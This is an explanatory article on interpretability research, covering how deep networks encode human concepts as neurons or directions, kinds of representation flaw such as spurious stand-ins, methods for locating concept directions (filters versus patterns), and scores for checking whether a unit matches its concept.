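# Finding and repairing misrepresented human concepts in deep networks

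## How networks represent concepts, and how a representation can be wrong

A deep neural network is a computer program that uses a long series of simple calculations to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "stop sign". Engineers choose the layout of the calculations, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in them over many examples until the outputs are right. Nobody decides what the intermediate results should stand for, but researchers who inspect a trained network find some that seem to track stripes, wheels or the octagonal outline of a sign. A *concept* is a property like these, which people can name and recognise in an input.

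The part of a network that seems to represent a concept often matches it poorly, and good answers can hide the mismatch. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, cites the case of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Such a network scores well on photographs like those in its training set but has little basis for telling the animals apart when the snow is missing. Interpretability research, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, includes finding such mismatches, repairing them and checking the repairs.

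### Neurons, vectors and directions

A network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single element that takes in numbers from several others and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron's output for a given input is its *activation*, and a layer's activations together form its activation vector. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the vector just before the final decision has 2,048 entries. Many image networks also arrange neurons in channels. Each channel applies one detector at every position in the image, and averaging its activations or taking their maximum gives one number per image.

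Suppose a layer has only three neurons and four photographs produce these (invented) activations:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Striped shirt | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Brick wall | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Chequered floor | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The weighted sum in the last column separates the striped pictures from the others at any cut-off between 1.2 and 2.0. No single neuron does this; the brick wall activates neuron 1 more than the shirt does, and the floor activates neuron 2 more than the zebra does. The sum's multipliers (0.8, 0.6, 0) form a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron, and the sum measures how far a photograph's activation vector extends along that arrow. A direction taken to represent a concept is called a *concept direction*, or concept activation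 vector. A single neuron is also a direction; neuron 1, for example, is (1, 0, 0). A *unit* is anything in the network that gives one number per input and might stand for a concept, including single neurons and concept directions.

A network can represent a concept in one neuron or as a direction across many. The next layer's weighted sums favour neither, because they can read a direction as easily as a single neuron. The nonlinear function somewhat favours single neurons because it acts on each one separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this makes the neuron axes meaningful in layers that have such a function, while the axes are arbitrary in places that lack one. Some training methods, such as dropout, instead favour spreading a concept across many neurons. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so a network that relies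 on any one of them makes larger errors.

Treating a concept as a direction is an approximation that works well for some concepts and badly for others. In a toy driving example from *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, moving an activation vector in a straight line from one car position to another took it through states where the model's output became garbled.

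### More concepts than neurons

A layer with 2,048 neurons can have at most 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but the world has more nameable properties than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one number. If the features are "cat" and "car", the layer can give +1 for a cat, −1 for a car and 0 for neither. A later step can recover both by treating positive values as cats and negative values as cars. It fails only when a cat and a car appear together, because they cancel to 0, the same value as for a picture with neither. If each concept appears independently in a fraction *p* of pictures, this readout explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance in each, which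 is about 95% at *p* = 0.05. It therefore works well when concepts are rare, whereas a purely linear readout of the same number never explains more than half the variance.

Superposition would explain why researchers often find *polysemantic units*, which respond to several unrelated concepts. But polysemantic units don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that when two concept directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though all the information stays cleanly separable. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. The cause matters for repair because choosing better directions removes the mixing if the axes are merely rotated, whereas overlapping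 directions interfere whichever axes one chooses.

Researchers use two kinds of network to get around mixed neurons. They train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on another network's activation vectors. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list much longer than the number of neurons. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, but they still have to work out what that is. In a small pilot on vision models, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 SAE features with 100 neurons, and an automated rater rated the features substantially easier to interpret. For a *concept bottleneck model*, designers instead name the concepts in advance. They train the model to predict those concepts and then compute its answer from the predictions.

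### Kinds of representation flaw

A *representation flaw* is a mismatch between the concept someone intended and either what a unit encodes or how the network uses that unit. Different flaws need different repairs, so it helps to distinguish them.

- The concept is missing. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, averaged the activation vectors of 100 pictures per class into a typical pattern, using ResNet-50 and a smaller classifier. Both had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pictures of cats, dogs and cars stayed close to their own class's pattern. Pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art that has no ImageNet class, scattered widely, and the classifiers spread them over many unrelated labels. This concerns one late layer, and a fainter trace of the concept may exist elsewhere.
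- The unit is too broad. A unit meant for "wheel" also fires on clock faces and dinner plates.
- The unit is too narrow. A unit meant for "dog" fires only on heads seen from the front. This flaw stays invisible until someone tries the right variation. Ponde and colleagues found that a typical pattern built from Indian streets fitted Turkish streets clearly worse than it fitted fresh Indian ones, while a pattern built from sleeping cats fitted standing cats about equally well.
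- The unit mixes unrelated concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) relates two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet-50: one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.
- The unit tracks a correlated stand-in. If the basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of example pictures, Freiesleben notes, a direction built from that set may stand for "orange". On those pictures nobody could tell the difference.
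- Two concepts are entangled, meaning that their directions overlap. Boilers and chimneys appear together on steam locomotives, and Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, take them as a pair that an engineer might want to pull apart. If the two directions each have length 1 and overlap by 0.6, pushing a picture one step towards "boiler" also raises its "chimney" reading by 0.6.
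- The network encodes the concept well and uses it wrongly, or doesn't use it. Freiesleben cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that an image classifier relied on gender to recognise aprons, which it associated with women. A bird classifier with an accurate "wing" neuron that has no effect on its answers would be the opposite case.

Whether a unit is flawed depends on what someone wants it to represent, and the distinction between "too broad" and "mixed" is especially unclear. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, fires for both cats and cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous, argued that cat faces and car fronts share a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate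 the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata's revised essay still describes it as detecting cats and cars. The neuron would work fairly well as a V-shape detector, but it is still a bad cat detector.

### Encoded, used, used as intended

Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. These conditions test whether the network encodes the concept and whether it uses it. Repair also requires asking whether the network uses the concept as intended. A "snow" unit in the husky classifier could track snow perfectly and influence every prediction, meeting both conditions, and still be the fault that needs repair.

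Comparing a unit's activations with labels can show that the unit encodes a concept, but not that anything downstream depends on it. To test that dependence, a researcher has to delete the unit or increase its activation and observe how the output changes. Judging whether the network uses the concept as intended also requires stating beforehand which outputs the concept should affect, and in which direction.

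Negative results need similar care. A weak linear readout doesn't prove that a concept is absent. In the cat-and-car example above, a linear readout does badly even though both concepts are almost fully recoverable. A network may also still use a concept even if deleting some units does no harm, since other units may carry the same information. Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, with six levels of claim. The lowest is that some decoder reads the feature better than chance. The highest requires an account of the features that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

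### Do networks learn human concepts at all?

Some researchers doubt that networks contain many human concepts to check. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) reject the assumption that networks learn human concepts merely from being trained to classify well. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate and cope with many different tasks. A classifier doesn't have to do either, and a shortcut is often enough for a single task. They add that removing a neuron that supposedly represents wings changes a bird classifier's performance marginally or not at all.

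Other evidence suggests that neurons are not arbitrary axes. *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that reported the cat-and-car neuron, described networks in which researchers could see a dog head being assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Bau and colleagues had already made the search for such concepts systematic in 2017 with Network Dissection. They compared the image regions where a channel was most active with regions that people had labelled, and found matching channels for colours, textures, materials, scenes, parts and objects. When they rotated the axes, the matches got worse, whereas rotation should have made no difference if neurons were arbitrary axes.

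Freiesleben examined that study in detail and was unimpressed. The study's score is the area shared by the active and labelled regions, divided by the total area they cover. The best examples shown scored about 30%, and the threshold for a match was 4%. Only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit in a ResNet, while "airplane" matched as many as 37. In follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. DeepMind (2018) also deleted neurons and found that the easily interpreted ones were no more important than the confusing ones.

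These are serious points against the idea of one neuron per concept. They are weaker against the idea that networks encode human concepts at all, which Freiesleben doesn't reject. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use. He also expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm, but this is a guess. When units duplicate one another, the effect of removing one is little evidence of what removing them all would do. Single units also sometimes have a clear effect. According to the newsletter item *What One Neuron Knows*, removing one unit associated with trees from an image-generating network cut the number of trees in its pictures by 53.3%.

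Cammarata's essay reopened the argument in 2026, drawing mostly on language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With current AI tools, he finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. For the newer Qwen3-32B, his figure is near 90%, but it is a share of "neuron poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. This matters because a looser standard raises the count without any change in the networks.

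Separate work by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gives Cammarata some support on a narrower point. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons in language models give as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features do. But sparse building blocks may not match human concepts. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network reuses consistently but that no human word describes, and a search that starts from a list of human labels cannot find those.

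There are too many matches between units and human concepts to be due to chance, but the matches are partial. Most of the evidence for them is about what units encode, and much less is about how the network uses that information. A unit's apparent meaning is therefore a hypothesis to check case by case.

### The order of the work

The tester first defines the concept by collecting inputs with and without it (the *probing dataset*) and recording which are which (the *concept labels*). The tester then finds the neuron, channel or direction that best matches those labels and tests it against the three questions. A large network has far too many units to check by hand, so automated methods search all of them for unintended concepts, and search possible inputs for cases where a concept fails. The next step is repair, either by editing the trained network directly or by training it further. Because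 concept directions overlap, changing one can damage others that were sound, so the tester must then retest those as well as the repaired concept.

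## Defining a concept and locating it in the network

A tester can define a concept such as "band-aid" for a network only by example, using positive inputs that contain the concept and negative inputs that lack it. The tester then searches for whatever distinguishes the two sets. If the sets also differ in some other way, the search picks up that difference too.

### Choosing the examples

ISIC2019 is a collection of 25,331 close-up pictures of skin lesions, which researchers use to train classifiers to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Some of the pictures contain band-aids, and Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that these appear mostly beside benign lesions. A tester who uses the band-aid pictures as positives and a random sample of the rest as negatives therefore unintentionally gets two sets that differ in diagnosis as well as in band-aids.

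As a rough model, suppose each property of a picture adds its own fixed vector to the activations. Subtracting the average activation vector of the negatives from that of the positives then gives the band-aid vector plus a share of every other property's vector. That share is the difference in how often the property occurs in the two sets. For example, if 95% of the positives and 65% of the negatives are benign (invented figures), the result includes 0.3 times the "benign" vector. A property that is equally common in both sets cancels out.

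The tester therefore has to match the sets on everything except the concept. For band-aids, both sets should come from the same diagnosis, or at least from the same mix of diagnoses. The band-aids should vary in colour, size and position. If they are all blue, the tester can't use them to distinguish band-aids from blue patches unless the negatives contain blue patches too. Matched pairs give the tightest control. The tester inserts the concept into a clean picture and keeps both versions, which then differ only in the insertion, although a pasted band-aid may not look quite like a real one.

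The negatives also determine how broad the concept is. If the negatives for "wheel" are all sky and grass, a detector for anything round will pass as a wheel detector. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heatmaps of the concepts behind a classifier's answer, takes its negatives from image regions that show other concepts. This helps only if some of those concepts are easy to confuse with the target.

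Sometimes a concept and its stand-in always appear together in the data. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a test set by Goyal and colleagues in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. A classifier may have learned only orientation, but a test with a colour direction will still show it as sensitive to colour. Goyal and colleagues addressed this by generating pictures that change one property and keep the other.

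A classifier can be accurate on new pictures even when its concept is badly specified, because new pictures usually contain the same coincidences as the training pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this on 148 object concepts in ResNet-50. For "horse", they trained a linear classifier on the activations of 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They ran it on more horse-free pictures until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing a horse. Then they trained a second classifier to separate those 50 mistakes from the original 50 horse-free pictures, so none of its examples contained a horse. Averaged over all the concepts, the second classifier still recognised the real object with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the first and 50% for guessing.

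The two classifiers' directions were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet". (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary classifier's success comes from things that merely accompany the concept. The similarity figure probably overstates this somewhat, because the first classifier chose the second one's examples, and a cow mistaken for a horse shares some real horse features. But the accuracy figures still show that a tester can't rely on accuracy to certify a concept.

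### Labelling neurons that already exist

The search that needs the least compute involves no training and looks for a neuron that already matches the concept. Network Dissection, the 2017 method described in the previous section, does this one channel at a time. Gupta and Narayanan explain that it counts an image region as active only where the channel's activation is above a cut-off, which only a small fraction of a percent of the channel's activations exceed. The method compares these regions with outlines of each concept that people have drawn on the images, so it can't label a channel with a concept that nobody outlined.

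CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, labels neurons using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP scores every probing picture against every word on a long list. The method then labels each neuron with the word whose scores most closely track the neuron's activations across the pictures. The tester needs only a word list and pictures without labels or outlines, but CLIP's mistakes become mistakes in the neuron labels.

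Newer methods often have a multimodal language model describe a neuron from the pictures that activate it most. Pahde and colleagues distinguish these pictures from those with the highest relevance scores, which estimate how much the neuron contributed to the prediction. The two selections can lead to different labels because a neuron can be very active on pictures where it hardly affects the prediction.

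Where concept labels exist, a tester can also score every neuron against every concept and check the scores against chance. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) do this in *ConceptTracer* using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, even when the relationship is nonlinear. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its score for that concept divided by the sum of its scores for all concepts. They shuffle the labels many times to see how high the scores and selectivity get by chance. They tested the method on TabPFN, a network for tabular data, with emergency-department records as inputs and diagnosis codes as concepts. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly tied to a specific concept. The exhaustive search found the most selective pairs, which were missed by a shortcut that trained small classifiers on a few promising neurons.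 Selectivity depends on the list of concepts, though, and a short list makes every neuron look more specialised.

Neuron labelling is a sensible first step because it's quick and its results are easy to inspect. It fails when a concept has no neuron of its own, when several neurons jointly represent it, or when the neuron that best matches it also responds to something unrelated.

### Fitting a direction or discovering one

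A tester with concept labels can combine neurons into a direction that represents the concept. The traditional method, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of positive and negative examples and uses its weights as the direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. The two methods often give very different directions.

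Without labels, the tester can look for directions that summarise the activations well. Matrix factorisation takes a table with one row per picture (or image region) and one column per neuron, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables. One lists a few directions, and the other lists how much of each direction every picture contains. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative entries, so a picture's activations are a sum of parts that never cancel. Singular value decomposition gives directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. A sparse autoencoder can find more directions than there are neurons.

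Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, add two steps to singular value decomposition. They rank the directions by their effect on the output, since a direction that varies a lot may not affect it. They then cluster the pictures that score highest on each direction, in case it mixes concepts. In the image classifier Inception V3, one direction for the class "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. Clustering split it into one direction for the police logo and another for dog fur.

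Graziani and colleagues argue for working without labels because testers otherwise find only the concepts they thought to ask about. But someone still has to work out what the discovered directions represent, and Pahde and colleagues point out in their medical study that there may be no direction that matches the concept the tester is looking for.

| Method | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
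| Labelling neurons | Probing pictures, plus outlines, concept labels or a captioning model | For a quick first look, or when one neuron may be enough |
| Fitting a direction | Positive and negative examples of a known concept | When the tester knows which concept to check or repair |
| Matrix factorisation | Unlabelled activations and time to inspect the results | When the concepts are unknown and a short list will do |
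| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations, a training run and time to inspect the results | When the concepts are unknown and probably outnumber the neurons |

### Why the best separator can be the wrong direction

Suppose *c* is 1 if a picture contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and *d* is a distractor, such as the picture's brightness, that varies independently of the concept. Neuron 1 outputs *a*₁ = *c* + *d*, and neuron 2 outputs *a*₂ = *d*. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses this example for brain recordings, where *d* might be a heartbeat that reaches both sensors.

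If brightness varies a lot, neuron 1 is a poor detector by itself. Subtracting neuron 2 fixes this, because *a*₁ − *a*₂ = *c*. A classifier that best separates the examples therefore has weights (1, −1). But adding the concept to a picture raises *a*₁ by 1 and doesn't change *a*₂, so it moves the activations along (1, 0). The weight of −1 on neuron 2 cancels the brightness, and neuron 2 carries no information about the concept.

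Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) the *filter* and (1, 0) the *pattern*. The difference matters when someone edits activations. A picture without the concept and with *d* = 0 has activations (0, 0). Moving one step along the pattern gives (1, 0), which is what the network would produce if the concept were there. Moving one step along the filter instead gives (1, −1), which corresponds to *c* = 2 and *d* = −1, so the edit adds twice as much of the concept as intended and also darkens the picture.

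The distractor largely determines the filter's direction. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues explain in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) that the filter has to be at right angles to the distractor to cancel it. If brightness added 2*d* to neuron 1 and *d* to neuron 2, the pattern would still be (1, 0), but the filter would become (1, −2), giving the neuron without the concept twice the weight of the one that has it.

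Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, brought this argument to concept directions. Write **a** for a picture's activation vector and *t* for its concept label. A filter comes from predicting the label from the activations. In ridge regression, one of the versions they compare, the direction **h** and an offset *b* minimise

Σ (*t* − **h**·**a** − *b*)² + λ‖**h**‖²,

where the last term discourages large weights. A pattern comes from predicting the activations from the label, so **h** and an offset vector **b** minimise

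Σ ‖**a** − *t***h** − **b**‖².

This splits into a separate one-variable regression for each neuron, with the solution

**h** = cov(**a**, *t*) / var(*t*).

In the two-neuron example, *t* = *c*. The covariance of *a*₁ with *c* is var(*c*), because *d* is independent of *c*, and the covariance of *a*₂ with *c* is zero. Dividing by var(*c*) gives (1, 0), as it should.

With yes-or-no labels the formula becomes even simpler. Let *t* be 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, let *p* be the fraction of positives, and let **m**₊ and **m**₋ be the average activation vectors of the two sets. The overall average is *p***m**₊ + (1 − *p*)**m**₋, so

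cov(**a**, *t*) = *p***m**₊ − *p*[*p***m**₊ + (1 − *p*)**m**₋] = *p*(1 − *p*)(**m**₊ − **m**₋).

Since var(*t*) is also *p*(1 − *p*), the pattern is **m**₊ − **m**₋, the difference of the class averages. Labels of +1 and −1 give half this vector, so the direction is the same. For concepts with more than two values, such as colour, *MAxBench* (2026) collects the differences between every pair of class averages and keeps the few directions that account for most of them.

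The difference of averages has practical advantages. If a random tenth of the positives don't contain the concept, the difference shrinks by a tenth but keeps its direction, whereas the wrong labels may change the direction of a classifier's boundary. Units of measurement also matter less. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the pattern by 1,000, as it should, but divides that neuron's weight in an unpenalised logistic classifier by 1,000. Small samples also leave a classifier's direction poorly determined. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable on 100 training pictures each, so many directions would have done equally well, and the result depended partly on the training algorithm.

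### How much the choice matters in practice

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in the data so that they could measure each concept's true direction. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the beak. They took the true direction for each picture to be its activations with the concept minus its activations without it. Patterns were closer than filters to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, on all three datasets. Filters were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. On the timestamp data, the best direction from non-negative matrix factorisation was closer to the true direction than the filter of a support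 vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier, but not as close as the pattern.

That comparison favors patterns, because the average of the true directions is a difference of averages. A fairer test is whether the direction helps with a repair. Pahde and colleagues retrained each classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp direction, then measured accuracy on a test set in which every picture had a timestamp.

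| Classifier | No penalty | SVM filter | Best of four filters | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |

The pattern reduced accuracy on clean pictures by at most two percentage points. Its lead was large for VGG16, moderate for EfficientNet-B0 and within the noise for the other two. For the real band-aids in ISIC2019, the choice barely affected accuracy: VGG16 scored 79% with the pattern and 78% with the SVM filter, and the other three classifiers did about as well with either. Those classifiers had relied little on band-aids, so there wasn't much to repair. For the brightened X-rays, a logistic filter scored 62% on the Vision Transformer and the pattern scored 61%. Patterns are therefore the better default for repair, but how much they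 help varies widely between networks.

The wrong direction can also mislead a test of what the network uses. Each class of cartoon bird depends on one part, so a small step along that part's direction should affect the class score consistently. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, patterns got the maximum score on this test and filters scored lower. For some wing pictures, the filter made the wing appear to count against the class that the wing defined. In ResNet18, both patterns and filters got the maximum score.

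Filters and patterns also differ in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 linear classifiers trained on the activations of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference of class averages had a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The classifier weights were far from both, with median similarities to the pattern of 0.30 and 0.23. When the researchers refitted each classifier on different parts of its data, the two least similar versions of its weights had a median similarity of about 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

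The right direction therefore depends on the task. A filter is right for detecting whether a picture contains a concept, because it cancels distractors. Adding the concept, weakening it or measuring the effect of changing it calls for a pattern, and removing it precisely takes both. In the two-neuron example, the filter computes the amount of the concept, *a*₁ − *a*₂ = *c*. Subtracting *c* times the pattern then turns (*c* + *d*, *d*) into (*d*, *d*), the activations of the same picture without the concept. Deleting everything along (1, 0) would leave (0, *d*), which also erases the brightness from neuron 1.

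A pattern doesn't correct for badly matched examples. It excludes *d* only because *d* is independent of the label. If band-aid pictures are brighter on average than the others, neuron 2 covaries with the label and brightness becomes part of the pattern.

### Choosing the layer

A concept may be easy to read in one layer and unreadable in another. Colours and edges usually appear early in an image classifier, and objects such as band-aids appear closer to the output. In the medical study, Pahde and colleagues trained directions at many depths of VGG16 and ResNet50. Directions in late layers could pick out chest X-rays that showed a pacemaker, while those in early layers could not. This order is only a rough guide, at least outside image classifiers, since Knauer and colleagues found their best-matching neurons in the first, middle and last layers of TabPFN.

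The best layer also depends on the task. Pahde and colleagues used the same kind of direction to find pictures with an artefact and to locate the artefact within them, and the best layer for one task was not always the best for the other. Middle layers worked better for locating timestamps, and early layers for locating the black circle that a microscope leaves around a lesion. It's safest to fit the direction at several depths and compare them on held-out pictures, using the task that the direction will serve.

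In a convolutional layer, the tester must also decide whether to keep information about position. Keeping every channel at every position gives a long vector, which differs between a band-aid at the top left and one at the bottom right. Taking each channel's maximum over all positions, as Pahde and colleagues did, removes that difference. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers built to ignore position generally matched the intended concept better.

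### Improving the labels with the direction

Concept labels are often incomplete, particularly in medicine, where labelling takes an expert's time. Pahde and colleagues therefore use a first, imperfect direction to find the missing labels. The tester fits a direction to a small set of pictures known to contain the artefact and computes a score **h**·**a** for every other picture. An expert reviews these pictures from the highest score down and corrects the labels. The tester then refits the direction on the corrected labels and repeats the process.

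Pahde and colleagues looked at the pictures that scored around the top 1% among those without an artefact label, for rulers in ISIC2019 and for pacemakers in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. All the examples they show contained an artefact that the original annotators had missed. Pictures near the classifier's boundary are also worth checking, since labelling errors can put them there.

A single neuron can also do the ranking, but generally less well than an SVM direction. Pahde and colleagues showed this by measuring how reliably each ranked artefact pictures above clean ones, for band-aids, rulers, pacemakers and several planted artefacts. They chose the best single neuron for each comparison on separate validation pictures. Some of the same researchers had argued for patterns, but they used filters here because ranking is a detection task.

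The procedure can miss examples of the concept because the expert sees only high-scoring pictures. If the first examples were all blue band-aids, beige ones may score low and never come up for review, and each round of refitting would then keep the concept too narrow. Checking a random sample of low-scoring pictures in every round guards against this. Once the labels are reliable, the tester can compute a pattern from them to use in the repair.

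## Measuring whether a unit matches its concept

Suppose a tester has found a unit that might represent "band-aid" and has reliable labels for that concept. Most tests of whether the unit matches the concept compute a single score from two lists. The first, **u**, contains the unit's activation on each picture in the probing dataset. The second, **c**, contains each picture's concept label, which is 1 if the concept is present, 0 if it's absent, or a probability if a model or several raters supplied the labels.

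*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 existing evaluation methods into this form of two lists and a formula. The methods include asking crowd workers whether a description suits a few pictures and using a program to compare activations with outlined objects, but in this form they differ mainly in where the labels come from and which formula they use. The formula matters a lot, because several popular ones can't distinguish the right label from one that is far too broad or too narrow.

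### The scores

Some formulas need yes-or-no activations. The tester picks a cut-off, often one that only the unit's top few percent of activations exceed, and counts the unit as active above it. Let *A* be the number of pictures on which the unit is active, *C* the number that contain the concept, and *B* the number for which both are true. Oikarinen and colleagues define:

- recall = *B* / *A*, the share of the active pictures that contain the concept;
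- precision = *B* / *C*, the share of the concept's pictures on which the unit is active;
- intersection over union (IoU) = *B* / (*A* + *C* − *B*), the pictures with both as a share of the pictures with either;
- F1 = 2*B* / (*A* + *C*), the harmonic mean of recall and precision. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues use recall and precision the opposite way from what many readers will expect. They treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, so recall is the share of the unit's active pictures that show the concept. Treating the unit as a detector of the concept swaps the two names. The same researchers have used both conventions. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines recall as the share of the concept's pictures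 on which the unit is active. A reported recall of 95% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

Other scores use the activations without a cut-off. The (Pearson) correlation over *N* pictures is

Σ (*u*ᵢ − mean of **u**)(*c*ᵢ − mean of **c**) / (*N* × standard deviation of **u** × standard deviation of **c**),

and cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random active picture has a higher concept label than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, suits labels that are probabilities. The tester lowers a cut-off on the labels step by step, computes recall and precision at each step, and averages the precision, weighting each step by how much recall it adds.

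Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that is active only on pets and a probing dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because all three active pictures show animals. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect precision because the unit is active on every dog and every cat. Only IoU scores "pet" above all the other labels. In the most common kind of human evaluation, raters look at the pictures that activate a unit most and judge whether the label describes them. This measures only recall, so careful raters would approve "animal" for the pet unit.

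### Checking the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two checks that any score should pass. Both checks take a unit and the label that fits it best, and compute the score before and after changing the label list. The missing-labels check imitates a label that is too narrow by changing each 1 in the list to 0 with probability one half. The extra-labels check imitates a label that is too broad by giving 1s to randomly chosen pictures until the list has about twice as many as before. The score should fall in both checks, and they counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

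The checks covered simulated units that match their concept perfectly and real units in eight settings, including image classifiers, a concept bottleneck model and two GPT-2 language models. A score passed if, on average, it fell for more than 90% of units in both checks, with both real and simulated units. Of the 18 scores tested, only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU clearly passed. F1 and IoU passed on average but did poorly in the final layer of a scene classifier, where they fell for only 57% of units when half the labels went missing, compared with 99% for correlation.

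Random deletions only roughly imitate a narrow label, because a real narrow label leaves out a coherent group of pictures. So Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks on ImageNet with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and the same five scores passed.

Recall fails the extra-labels check however common the concept is. It is calculated only from pictures on which the unit is active, so extra 1s on other pictures don't change it, and extra 1s on active pictures can only raise it. Precision fails the missing-labels check because deleting half the labels at random removes about half of *B* and half of *C*, which leaves the ratio roughly the same.

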